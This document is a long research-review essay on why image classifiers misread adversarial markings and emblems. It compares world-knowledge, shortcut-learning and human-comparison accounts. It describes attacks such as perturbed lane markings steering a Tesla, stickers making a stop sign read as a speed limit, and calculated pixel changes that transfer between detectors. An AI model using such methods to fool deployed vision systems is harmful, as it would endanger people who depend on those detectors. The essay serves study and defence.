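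No one in the game used a marking, but machines also fail to catch absurd answers when a marking causes them, as with the turtle. MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019) describes an attack in which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent slightly modified a road's lane markings so that a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane. A human driver might follow a misleading line for a moment, but would know that no highway authority paints a lane that leads into oncoming cars.

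### What missing knowledge leaves unexplained

The world-knowledge view explains well why nothing corrects the "rifle" label, but it has more trouble explaining where the label comes from. The classifier recognised an unaltered print of the same turtle, although it lacked knowledge of turtles in both cases. The prints differed only in their surface pattern, so missing knowledge cannot by itself explain why the classifier recognised one and not the other.

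The toy emblem program poses the same problem for this view. It had no information about what emblems are for, yet it failed only when the grain was calculated rather than random. People who have never seen the red crystal don't know its purpose either, but a faint grain over the picture does not make them see a different shape.

Lake and colleagues borrow an example from two psychologists, Murphy and Medin, who pointed out that wood and money both burn, but people connect "flammable" much more closely with wood. People's knowledge of what wood and money are for affects which features they treat as important. This suggests that causal knowledge can help a perceiver choose which features of a marking to use, as well as check a finished answer. People make emblems for other people to see, so a pattern too faint to see can't be part of the message. A learner that knew this would give such patterns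 no weight, but a training algorithm that only lowers the loss will use any pattern that helps.

Lake and colleagues also observe that relating what we perceive to its causal source "provides strong priors", meaning well-founded expectations about what is likely. They connect this with analysis by synthesis, the theory that we perceive things by modelling the process that produced them. A machine could use this idea to check its answer against the picture. For example, stickers caused a stop sign to be misread as "Speed Limit 45". Checking whether that label suits the scene would not catch the error, because speed limit signs do stand beside roads. But if a program drew a speed limit sign and compared it with the picture, the drawing would not account for the red octagon, while a drawing of a stop sign with stickers on it would account for nearly everything.

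This reply makes the view more plausible but also changes it. Its defenders now accept that the error begins with the patterns a model has learned, which are the whole explanation in a rival account, but they add that better knowledge would have kept the model from relying on them. Success with pen strokes on a plain background doesn't show this, so they would need a system that interprets images by inferring their causes and withstands a calculated attack on photographs.

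A further difficulty is that causal reasoning is slow, while people take in a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues suggest that neural networks could learn to predict the results of such reasoning without going through all the steps. Such a network would again map pixels to answers, and an attacker could presumably calculate a pattern to fool it.

*Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2019) also objects that Lake and colleagues recommend causality, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology but give no insight into how to achieve them. The objection is unfair about causality, since the handwriting program is a working example, but it is reasonable about purposes, which matter more for emblems.

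Lake and colleagues leave open whether a machine should learn this knowledge or have it built in. They discuss a network from Facebook's researchers that judged whether small towers of blocks would fall, and did as well as people on simple real images. It needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to learn that one judgement. The view therefore doesn't imply that neural networks can never acquire common sense. If one network fails, that shows only that it hasn't acquired common sense or hasn't used it.

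### How the holders' positions have moved

Joshua Tenenbaum, one of Lake's co-authors, still doubts that training ever larger models on ever more data is the best route to human-like intelligence. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) cites a January 2025 study in which Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed stacks of blocks to language models that could take in images. The models could name the colours of the blocks, but struggled to match people's judgements of whether a stack was stable. This result fits the world-knowledge view, because the models recognised what was in a picture better than they understood it, though they are well behind current models.

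Tenenbaum has changed his mind about the remedy. He now uses language models as one component, to turn a description into a short program that simulates the situation. He also rejects the "hard-coded formalisms" of classical AI and of earlier work in his own tradition. His current hypothesis is that people build a small model for each situation, with only the relevant facts, instead of keeping one huge model of the world in their heads. For the ramen sign, the model might contain an owner, a board, a driver and what each person wants.

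Tenenbaum's group built a prototype that judges how strong athletes are from the results of team contests and can take account of unexpected news, such as an athlete having a stomach virus. When such news was added, the prototype's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model alone. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and acknowledges that in every field where his approach predicts human reasoning well, scientists wrote at least part of the world model by hand.

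When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, Gary Marcus wrote that the problems he had been pointing out for 25 years remained, including the lack of a world model in chess. That December, Marketplace (2025) interviewed him on why he considers world models key to artificial general intelligence. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he says a world model needs explicit, structured knowledge of time, space, causality, people and objects that a system can retrieve directly. He doubts that the neural-network approach of Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, will meet this definition.

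In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that the model wrote itself compact symbolic notes on how each environment worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus accepted that the model builds symbolic world models and called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade. He added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. He has changed his assessment of what AI systems can do, but still thinks they need world models. The puzzles have exact rules that a player can discover by experiment, whereas an emblem's purpose depends on conventions and other people's intentions.

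He and Davis still hold their broader position. In their post *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, they return to their 2015 argument and maintain that the problem remains.

Mitchell was more cautious from the start, writing in 2023 that AI systems "seem to be lacking" rich models of the world. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) surveyed the arguments on both sides in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. In February 2025, Mitchell wrote a two-part post in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, on the evidence for and against world models in language models, which suggests she regards the question as open.

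Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that having a world model is not enough to show that a system understands as people do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that making models bigger will soon stop improving them. If scaling keeps working, systems may pick up much of the missing knowledge without anyone designing it in.

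### What the view predicts

If this view is right, a system with more knowledge of causes and purposes should misread fewer markings. Vision-language models are a natural way to test this, since many can describe what a no-entry sign is for.

Knowledge should make a system's answer depend on the surroundings, so it should read the same red disc one way on a restaurant and another way on a post at the entrance to a street. If knowledge serves only to check answers, errors that clash with the scene should become rarer, while errors that fit the scene persist. A system would stop reporting a rifle in an aquarium but might still report the wrong road sign at a junction. If knowledge also affects which features a model relies on, as the reply drawn from Lake and colleagues suggests, then faint patterns calculated to mislead the model should lose much of their effect, even when the wrong answer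 fits the scene.

A model that explains an emblem's purpose correctly but is as easy to fool as an old classifier would count against this last prediction. Defenders of the view could answer that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it when it labels a picture. Researchers could test that defence by having the model work out who put the marking there, and why, before it labels the picture. If the model still made errors just as often, the defence would look weak.

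## The view that machines misread because they learn patterns people do not use

A rival to the world-knowledge view is that classifiers misread images because they learn patterns in training that separate the labels but that people do not use. On this view, some of these patterns are cues anyone can see, such as the grass behind a cow, and others are too faint for people to notice but still predict the label in new photographs.

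### Stars, moons and cows

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. Such a rule relies on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people mean by the label. In the paper's toy example, a small network sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network labels new pictures with the same layout correctly. When the researchers move the shapes, it does no better than guessing, because it had learned to sort by position.

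A model can correctly sort the training pictures by position, outline or size (the moons are smaller), and nothing in those pictures shows which rule the designers wanted. Test pictures with the same layout cannot show it either.

Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can label many of them by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets solve the problem, because these still contain systematic biases of this kind.

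The surroundings also mattered in the causal model of the red disc, but only as evidence for which explanation was more likely. A network that uses grass as a shortcut for detecting animals can detect them where there are none. Geirhos and colleagues mention an empty green hillside that a network labelled a "herd of grazing sheep".

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Two years earlier, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had tested for one such shortcut, relying on texture instead of shape. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were the standard image classifiers of the time, and many researchers assumed that they recognised objects by shape. The cue-conflict test uses pictures that combine the outline of one kind of object with the surface of another; the best-known example is a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a widely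 used CNN, gave the original cat photograph 71.1% for "tabby cat" and the altered one 63.9% for "Indian elephant".

The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories, using a program that redraws one picture with the surface of another. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise that limited further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

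> shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

To find out whether the training photographs were responsible, the team redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. This mostly kept the outlines of objects but made their surface textures useless as a cue. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The network's design was the same, and nobody had given it any knowledge of cats or elephants, so the change in its answers came from the data.

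The team also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline. It put the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers trained and tested it on the redrawn pictures, the figure fell to 10.0%. Ordinary photographs evidently contain enough local detail for a network to do fairly well without outlines.

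### What later tests found

Work from 2025 and 2026 has weakened the claim about texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant skin covered both the cat and the background, so the texture took up more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on redrawn pictures did.

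Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the pictures are hard to recognise. They asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, participants scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People may therefore have shown such a strong preference for shape in 2018 partly because they couldn't name some of the textures.

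Kim and colleagues also show how much the shape-bias score depends on the choice of labels. When CNNs chose from all the ImageNet labels, they named the shape in an average of 4% of the pictures, the texture in 21%, and neither in the other three-quarters. When they chose only from the test's own categories, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Dividing the shape average by the sum of the two averages gives a shape bias of 16% with the full set of labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same pictures. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures also gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

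Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by removing one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remained. When they smoothed away fine surface detail, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy, which suggests that it did not depend strongly on texture. It kept 83% when they cut each picture into nine squares and shuffled them. With 36 squares it kept only 28%, while the same design with modern training kept 62% and people kept 76%. The network with basic training seems to have depended on medium-sized parts, such as an ear or a wheel, which the finer cuts break up.

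This experiment had only 20 participants, and a ResNet-50 had labelled most of its pictures with high confidence. Still, its results fit the 2018 patch experiment quite well. Older networks relied on local detail more than people do, but "texture" was probably too narrow a name for that detail.

Training with language appears to narrow the gap. Of the models that Burgert and colleagues tested, those with vision-language training came closest to people. The vision-language model they tested was CLIP, an early one from 2021, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models of 2026. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image models favoured texture, while models trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) obtained a similar shift with training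 that imitates the development of human eyesight. Both papers used versions of the cue-conflict test, so the size of the shifts is uncertain.

### Patterns too faint to see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the tiny changes in adversarial examples act on patterns that people cannot see but that do predict the label in ordinary photographs. These patterns differ from cues such as grass or elephant skin, which people could use if they wanted to.

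Their definitions cover a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* is any rule that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. E is the average over the data, and δ is a change that an attacker may make, usually one too small for people to notice.

> *f* is useful if E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
>
> *f* is robust if E[ lowest value of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

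The product *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label. A robust feature still agrees with the label on average after the worst change the attacker can make. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but the attacker can make it disagree with the label on average.

The toy emblem program from earlier has a feature of this kind. Suppose that photographs with the emblem score +3 and an equal number without it score −3. Dividing by 3 turns the scores into +1 and −1, so the average of *y* · *f* is 1, the highest possible value. The calculated grain moved a score by 5, or 1.67 after the division. If it moves every photograph's score that far in the wrong direction, the average falls to −0.67 and the feature becomes wrong on every photograph.

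Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues observe that it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

### Training on wrong labels

To test the claim, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled from beginning to end:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on correctly labelled photographs.
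2. They took each training photograph, of a dog for example, and chose a wrong label, such as "cat".
3. They changed the pixels slightly so that the classifier would label the photograph "cat", although people would still recognise the dog.
4. They put the altered photograph into a new training set under the label "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on this set alone, then tested it on untouched photographs with the correct labels.

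In one version they picked each wrong label at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, labelling every dog "cat", giving every cat some other particular label, and so on. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
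| Altered photographs, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Every photograph the new classifier trained on would look mislabelled to a person, yet it labelled many real cats "cat". The altered dogs had nothing visible in common with cats, so it must have learned about cats from the small changes. If those changes had only exploited accidental flaws in the first classifier, training on them would not have helped the new one recognise real cats.

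The fixed-rule version is the harder test because visible dog features in its training set always go with the label "cat". A classifier that learned those features would label real dogs "cat" and score close to zero. The actual accuracy was 43.7%, so the faint patterns often outweighed visible ones that pointed to a different answer.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a classifier that already resisted attacks. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy and considerable resistance to attacks. Because the training method had not changed, this result again points to the data as the source of the vulnerability.

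Their account also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn similar non-robust features. The researchers trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, and the designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

### Errors with no pattern in them

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper from several researchers, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the altered photographs might contain faint traces of visible cat features. He trained a simple classifier using only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label set, so some visible information had leaked in. On the fixed-rule set it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing, so he found no leakage there.

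Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet figure. The paper's result for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so leakage may explain more of the random-label result than he suggests. The fixed-rule result is much better evidence, and Goh himself considers it plausible that non-robust features account for most of it.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more serious difficulty. He designed an attack that had to fool one network while ten others, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points, still gave the correct label. It fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but it made a newly trained network give the attacker's chosen label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with his own adversarial examples, the new classifier scored 2.5% on ordinary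 photographs, compared with 23.7% when standard adversarial examples were used. His changes to the images evidently taught it nothing useful about the real categories.

Nakkiran also built a case in which the data hold no faint patterns to exploit. The pictures are all black or all white, with some pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), a simple rule based on brightness would withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a network until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and then a change of 0.01 could flip its label for almost every test picture. A network that stopped training early did not have this weakness, which showed that the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

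Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had not claimed adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still use non-robust features that help them on ordinary data. The original paper says this in a footnote, though its title suggests the stronger claim. They added that Nakkiran's examples do not fool other networks and that a new network learns nothing from them, which is what they would expect if attacks carry over between networks through shared features. For an adversary who cannot inspect the target system, the attacks that carry over matter most.

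Nakkiran also objects that, by this definition, every collection of pictures has non-robust features, because for any robust feature someone could construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all ordinary data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their formal terms do not fully capture the idea and rely on the experiments instead. This seems reasonable, but it means the theory does not predict which patterns a network will use.

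Later papers have refined this view. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are real properties of the world, and tests whether they remain useful under other training methods. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the result as showing that these features help only when a network learns from labels. This limits the claim that the features are real, but most systems that detect emblems presumably do learn from labels.

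*Natural Jammers* also reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, so some accidental misreadings may have the same source as those that adversaries cause. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found such features in medical images, so they are not limited to photographs of everyday objects.

### Whether geometry would be enough

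Small changes that make a network misread a picture might exist whatever the network has learned, because a picture consists of so many numbers. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as "Adversarial Spheres", tested this idea on data with no textures or backgrounds. Each item is a point with 500 coordinates on one of two hollow spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network has to identify which sphere the point is on.

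A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that could only move a point along its own sphere still found errors. It had to move random points on the inner sphere an average of only 0.18 to reach an error, although two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

On a globe, a polar cap that covers 1% of the surface ends about 11 degrees from the pole, and most places are far from it. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of the surface reaches to within about 6 degrees of the equator, and most points are close to its edge. If a network's errors fill that cap, most points are close to an error. Any other arrangement of errors covering the same area would put points closer to an error on average.

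Gilmer and colleagues prove a limit that depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions, *n*. The average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √*n*, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. With *n* = 500, the formula gives these limits:

| Share of points that the network gets wrong | Greatest average distance to an error |
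|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. If photographs behaved like these spheres, an excellent classifier would still have errors close to almost every picture, even if it used no shortcuts or non-robust features.

Photographs may not behave like that, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. They trained a network that misread 0.7% of handwritten digits, and its nearest errors were on average 1.3 away from the digits. They then described a hypothetical region that would contain 1% of the digits but lie 6.59 away on average. Geometry would therefore allow a digit classifier to be far more robust than theirs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar limit for any category that takes up enough of the space of possible pictures, so how far the limit applies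 to real categories depends on how much of that space they fill. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) assumes the opposite, that the data form a thin surface inside a much larger space. A network can label the surface correctly and still be wrong just off it, and many directions lead off it.

A classifier can avoid errors even on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates the spheres almost perfectly, including under attack. Gilmer and colleagues also found that a simpler network, better suited to spheres, learned a perfect solution when given unlimited training data.

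Geometry can explain why small errors lie close by, but it does not explain the relabelling experiment, in which a new classifier learned about real cats from the changes. The geometric limit also applies to every classifier, including a person who sorted the same points, so it cannot by itself explain why a faint grain changes the machine's answer and not the person's.

### A repainted emblem

None of these experiments used an emblem, but a toy example shows how the account would apply to one. Suppose a relief agency marks its lorries with a white anchor on a green panel. A developer trains a detector on photographs of new lorries, all with the same bright green vinyl and machine-cut edges. The amount of green, the fine texture along the edges and the outline of the anchor all predict the label, but training happens to give the outline the least weight. The detector adds the three contributions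 and reports the emblem if the total is above 3.

| Picture | Green | Edge texture | Outline | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New lorry | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | Emblem |
| Same emblem, repainted by hand in a duller green | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 | Nothing |
| Green vinyl advertisement with no anchor | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | Emblem |

People would read all three correctly, because the anchor is still legible after the repainting and absent from the advertisement. The detector misses the repainted anchor and reports one in the advertisement, although nobody has attacked the detector.

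Training on photographs with many shades and kinds of paint would probably make the detector rely more on the outline, much as training on redrawn ImageNet pictures did for ResNet-50. The detector would still need to use colour, however, if it has to accept a faded green and reject a blue.

The most vulnerable cue may also depend on where the camera is. Burgert and colleagues found that models for everyday photographs relied mainly on shape, while models for medical images relied more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Weathering or rough repainting might therefore impair recognition of an emblem more on a roof than on a door, though the researchers did not test this.

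Repainting changes cues that people can see and might question, but they might not notice a change to non-robust features. Such a change could also fool detectors from different suppliers if they were trained on similar photographs, in which case a second detector would be a poor check on the first.

If vision-language models turn out to misread fewer emblems, the reason could be that they trained on more varied pictures, as this view would suggest, or what they have learned about purposes, as the world-knowledge view would suggest. To tell which, researchers would have to compare models that trained on the same pictures but differ in what they have learned about the emblem's purpose.

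## The view that the gap between people and machines is overstated

Chaz Firestone, a cognitive scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues think the difference between how people and machines see an image is smaller than it looks, though both accounts above assume it is large. They argue that people can often tell which label a machine will give a strange image, and that many comparisons of people and machines put one side at a disadvantage.

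### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested people on pictures designed to mislead a classifier. Many were fooling images, meaningless patterns that a classifier labels as a familiar object. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet, an influential early network, labelled "bagel". The researchers told participants that a machine sometimes gave surprising answers about pictures, and asked them to guess its answer for each one.

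The study had eight experiments, 1,800 online participants and five sets of images from published attacks. The sets were 48 patterns like the blob, 8 squares of coloured static, 100 handwritten digits with altered pixels, 22 photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and 106 computer-rendered objects. The objects came from Athalye and colleagues, whose method also produced the turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle".

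In the first experiment, each pattern appeared with the machine's label and another label picked at random. Participants chose the machine's label 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A crude cue such as colour might have been enough to explain this, since bagels are golden and pinwheels usually aren't. The second experiment therefore offered the machine's first and second choices, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". Participants still favoured the first choice. In another version, the researchers asked "What is this?" and offered 48 labels, without asking about a machine. Participants agreed with the machine about as often as when they were guessing its answer.

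Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like a thing and looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A classifier can't report this difference because it must choose the best label on its list, and the participants had to do the same. "Bagel" may therefore mean only that the blob resembles a bagel more than anything else on the list. The ramen logo fits this explanation well, since people also think it looks like a no-entry sign but can add that it isn't one.

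The explanation works less well when the correct label is on the list. The classifier that Eykholt and colleagues attacked could have labelled the altered stop sign "Stop". The experiment with altered digits is similarly limited, because participants could not choose the original digit and had to pick the best of nine wrong answers. Their choices can show that a damaged 4 looks a little like a 7, but not that anyone would read it as a 7.

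### Counting the agreement again

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement. Most of the original figures gave the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, however narrowly. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the machine about once, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine by this method.

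The table sets the original measure beside the average share of pictures on which a participant chose the machine's label.

| Images and choice offered | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
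| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both measures are correct. The first shows that agreement above chance was widespread, and the second shows that it was usually slight. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the pictures. The result for the rendered objects matters most for markings, because this kind of attack also works on solid objects in front of a camera. Participants in that experiment did only somewhat better than a coin toss, even though the alternative label was random.

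Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments, using ten of the original patterns and alternative labels that shared an obvious feature with each. One pattern, which a network labelled "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve, so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network had been over 99% confident with a thousand labels to choose from. People could apparently use the orange curve to rule out some labels, but they saw little that pointed specifically to a volcano.

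The researchers used their own judgement to choose alternatives that would make the task hard, so 28.5% probably understates how well people would do with an easier list. Other experiments don't depend on that choice. The team made its own coloured static to fool two networks, and asked people to pick which of three squares matched a given label. Agreement with the networks was at chance overall, and wasn't reliably higher for any single picture.

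Zhou and Firestone had expected some failures. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda whose pixels had been changed very slightly, but they attributed this to the limits of eyesight. Some such changes are too small for a monitor to display, so a person's failure to notice them is weak evidence of how the brain sorts objects into categories. This is a fair point about tiny changes, but it does not cover attacks that people can see. Dujmović and colleagues mention attacks that change an object's colours or turn it to an unusual angle, and the stickers on the stop sign are also visible.

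In their "knowable noise" conjecture, Zhou and Firestone expect that if an attack is visible, works under varied conditions and fools several accurate systems, people will tend to judge the result similar to the label the attacker chose. The logos that Zhang and colleagues pasted into photographs seem to fit, since an elephant logo pushed the label towards "elephant". But an abstract pattern of black and white stickers does not obviously resemble a speed limit of 45. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 patterns to which ten networks gave almost the same labels. People chose those labels more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the pattern. The conjecture may therefore be true only in the weak sense that the picture resembles the attacker's label more than most other things.

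### Changes that sway people too

Some changes designed for machines also affect people, even when those people do not know that anyone is trying to influence them. This is a stronger reason to think that people and machines have something in common. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found this effect in an experiment reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*.

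Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten flashes of random noise followed, lasting 20 milliseconds each, to cut short further processing. Participants then pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had altered some pictures so that ten networks would choose the wrong label. They changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255. People could notice these changes, but when they had time, the changes did not generally affect how they labelled the picture. For comparison, the researchers also turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength but almost entirely removed its effect on networks.

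People made more errors when the pattern was the right way up than when it was upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who include this experiment as the first in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, estimate that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher. Two networks that the researchers had not used to design the changes were fooled 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the kind of picture.

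Some errors might have occurred because the changes hid useful details, such as the edge of an ear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. For example, they might show people an aeroplane altered to make networks report a dog, and offer only "cat" and "dog" as answers. More than half the time, people chose the label the alteration favoured. Damage to the picture could not explain this, because it would not make an aeroplane look more like a dog than a cat.

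Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit and made the changes smaller. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side. Both might show an omelette, one altered to make networks report a cat and the other a truck. Participants chose which version looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Their answers tended to follow the alterations, so they weren't just choosing the sharper picture each time.

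The effect was small. When no pixel changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people picked the version that the alteration favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to design the changes. Changes of up to 16 levels had more influence on people's choices between two odd answers, but even then people made few errors when asked what a picture showed.

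Veerabadran and colleagues also describe a 2020 study in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to imitate cells in the macaque brain that respond to faces. They used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category, and both people and monkeys responded as the network predicted. The changes were easy to see, so participants may have guessed what response the researchers wanted, though this is less plausible for the monkeys.

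The result about faint changes complicates the learned-patterns view. If people respond even slightly to the changes that mislead networks, then they may use some non-robust features but give them little weight. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle regularities in natural images. They also compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks, a newer design that came from language processing. When people chose between pictures altered to fool one type or the other, they more often found the changes designed for self-attention networks convincing. These changes tended to follow the edges of objects. The gap between people and machines may therefore depend partly on which machines researchers test.

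It is less clear why people resist these changes so much better when they have time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a longer look lets the brain use feedback connections, through which later stages of processing influence earlier ones. That would fit the idea that people check a first impression against what they know. But they also think people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, though to different attacks from those designed on these networks. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

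### What a fair test would look like

Firestone's later work is about how to make such comparisons fair. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) point out that people often know more than they can put into words. For example, someone who wrongly predicts the path of a ball released from a swinging pendulum may still put a cup in the right place to catch it. If researchers only ask people to describe what they perceive, they can miss such knowledge and make people and machines look more different than they are.

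Lepori and Firestone's own evidence comes from sound. Earlier researchers had distorted spoken commands so heavily that no participant could write them down, although speech-recognition software could still transcribe them. Lepori and Firestone set easier tasks, each with 100 participants and a 50% chance of guessing correctly. People could tell a distorted phrase from the same recording played backwards 70.6% of the time, though this fell to 63.8% when the experiment was repeated. They chose the right last word for phrases such as "It is no use crying over spilled" in about 68% of trials, and the right answer to spoken arithmetic problems such as "six minus two" in 64.6%. People had evidently understood part of what they said was noise, but the software had transcribed the whole command.

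In a similar test for markings, people would say which of two signs someone had tampered with, or whether anything about a sign seemed odd. This could be more useful than having them guess the machine's label. A guard who doesn't know that a camera reads a stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" might still notice the stickers and report them.

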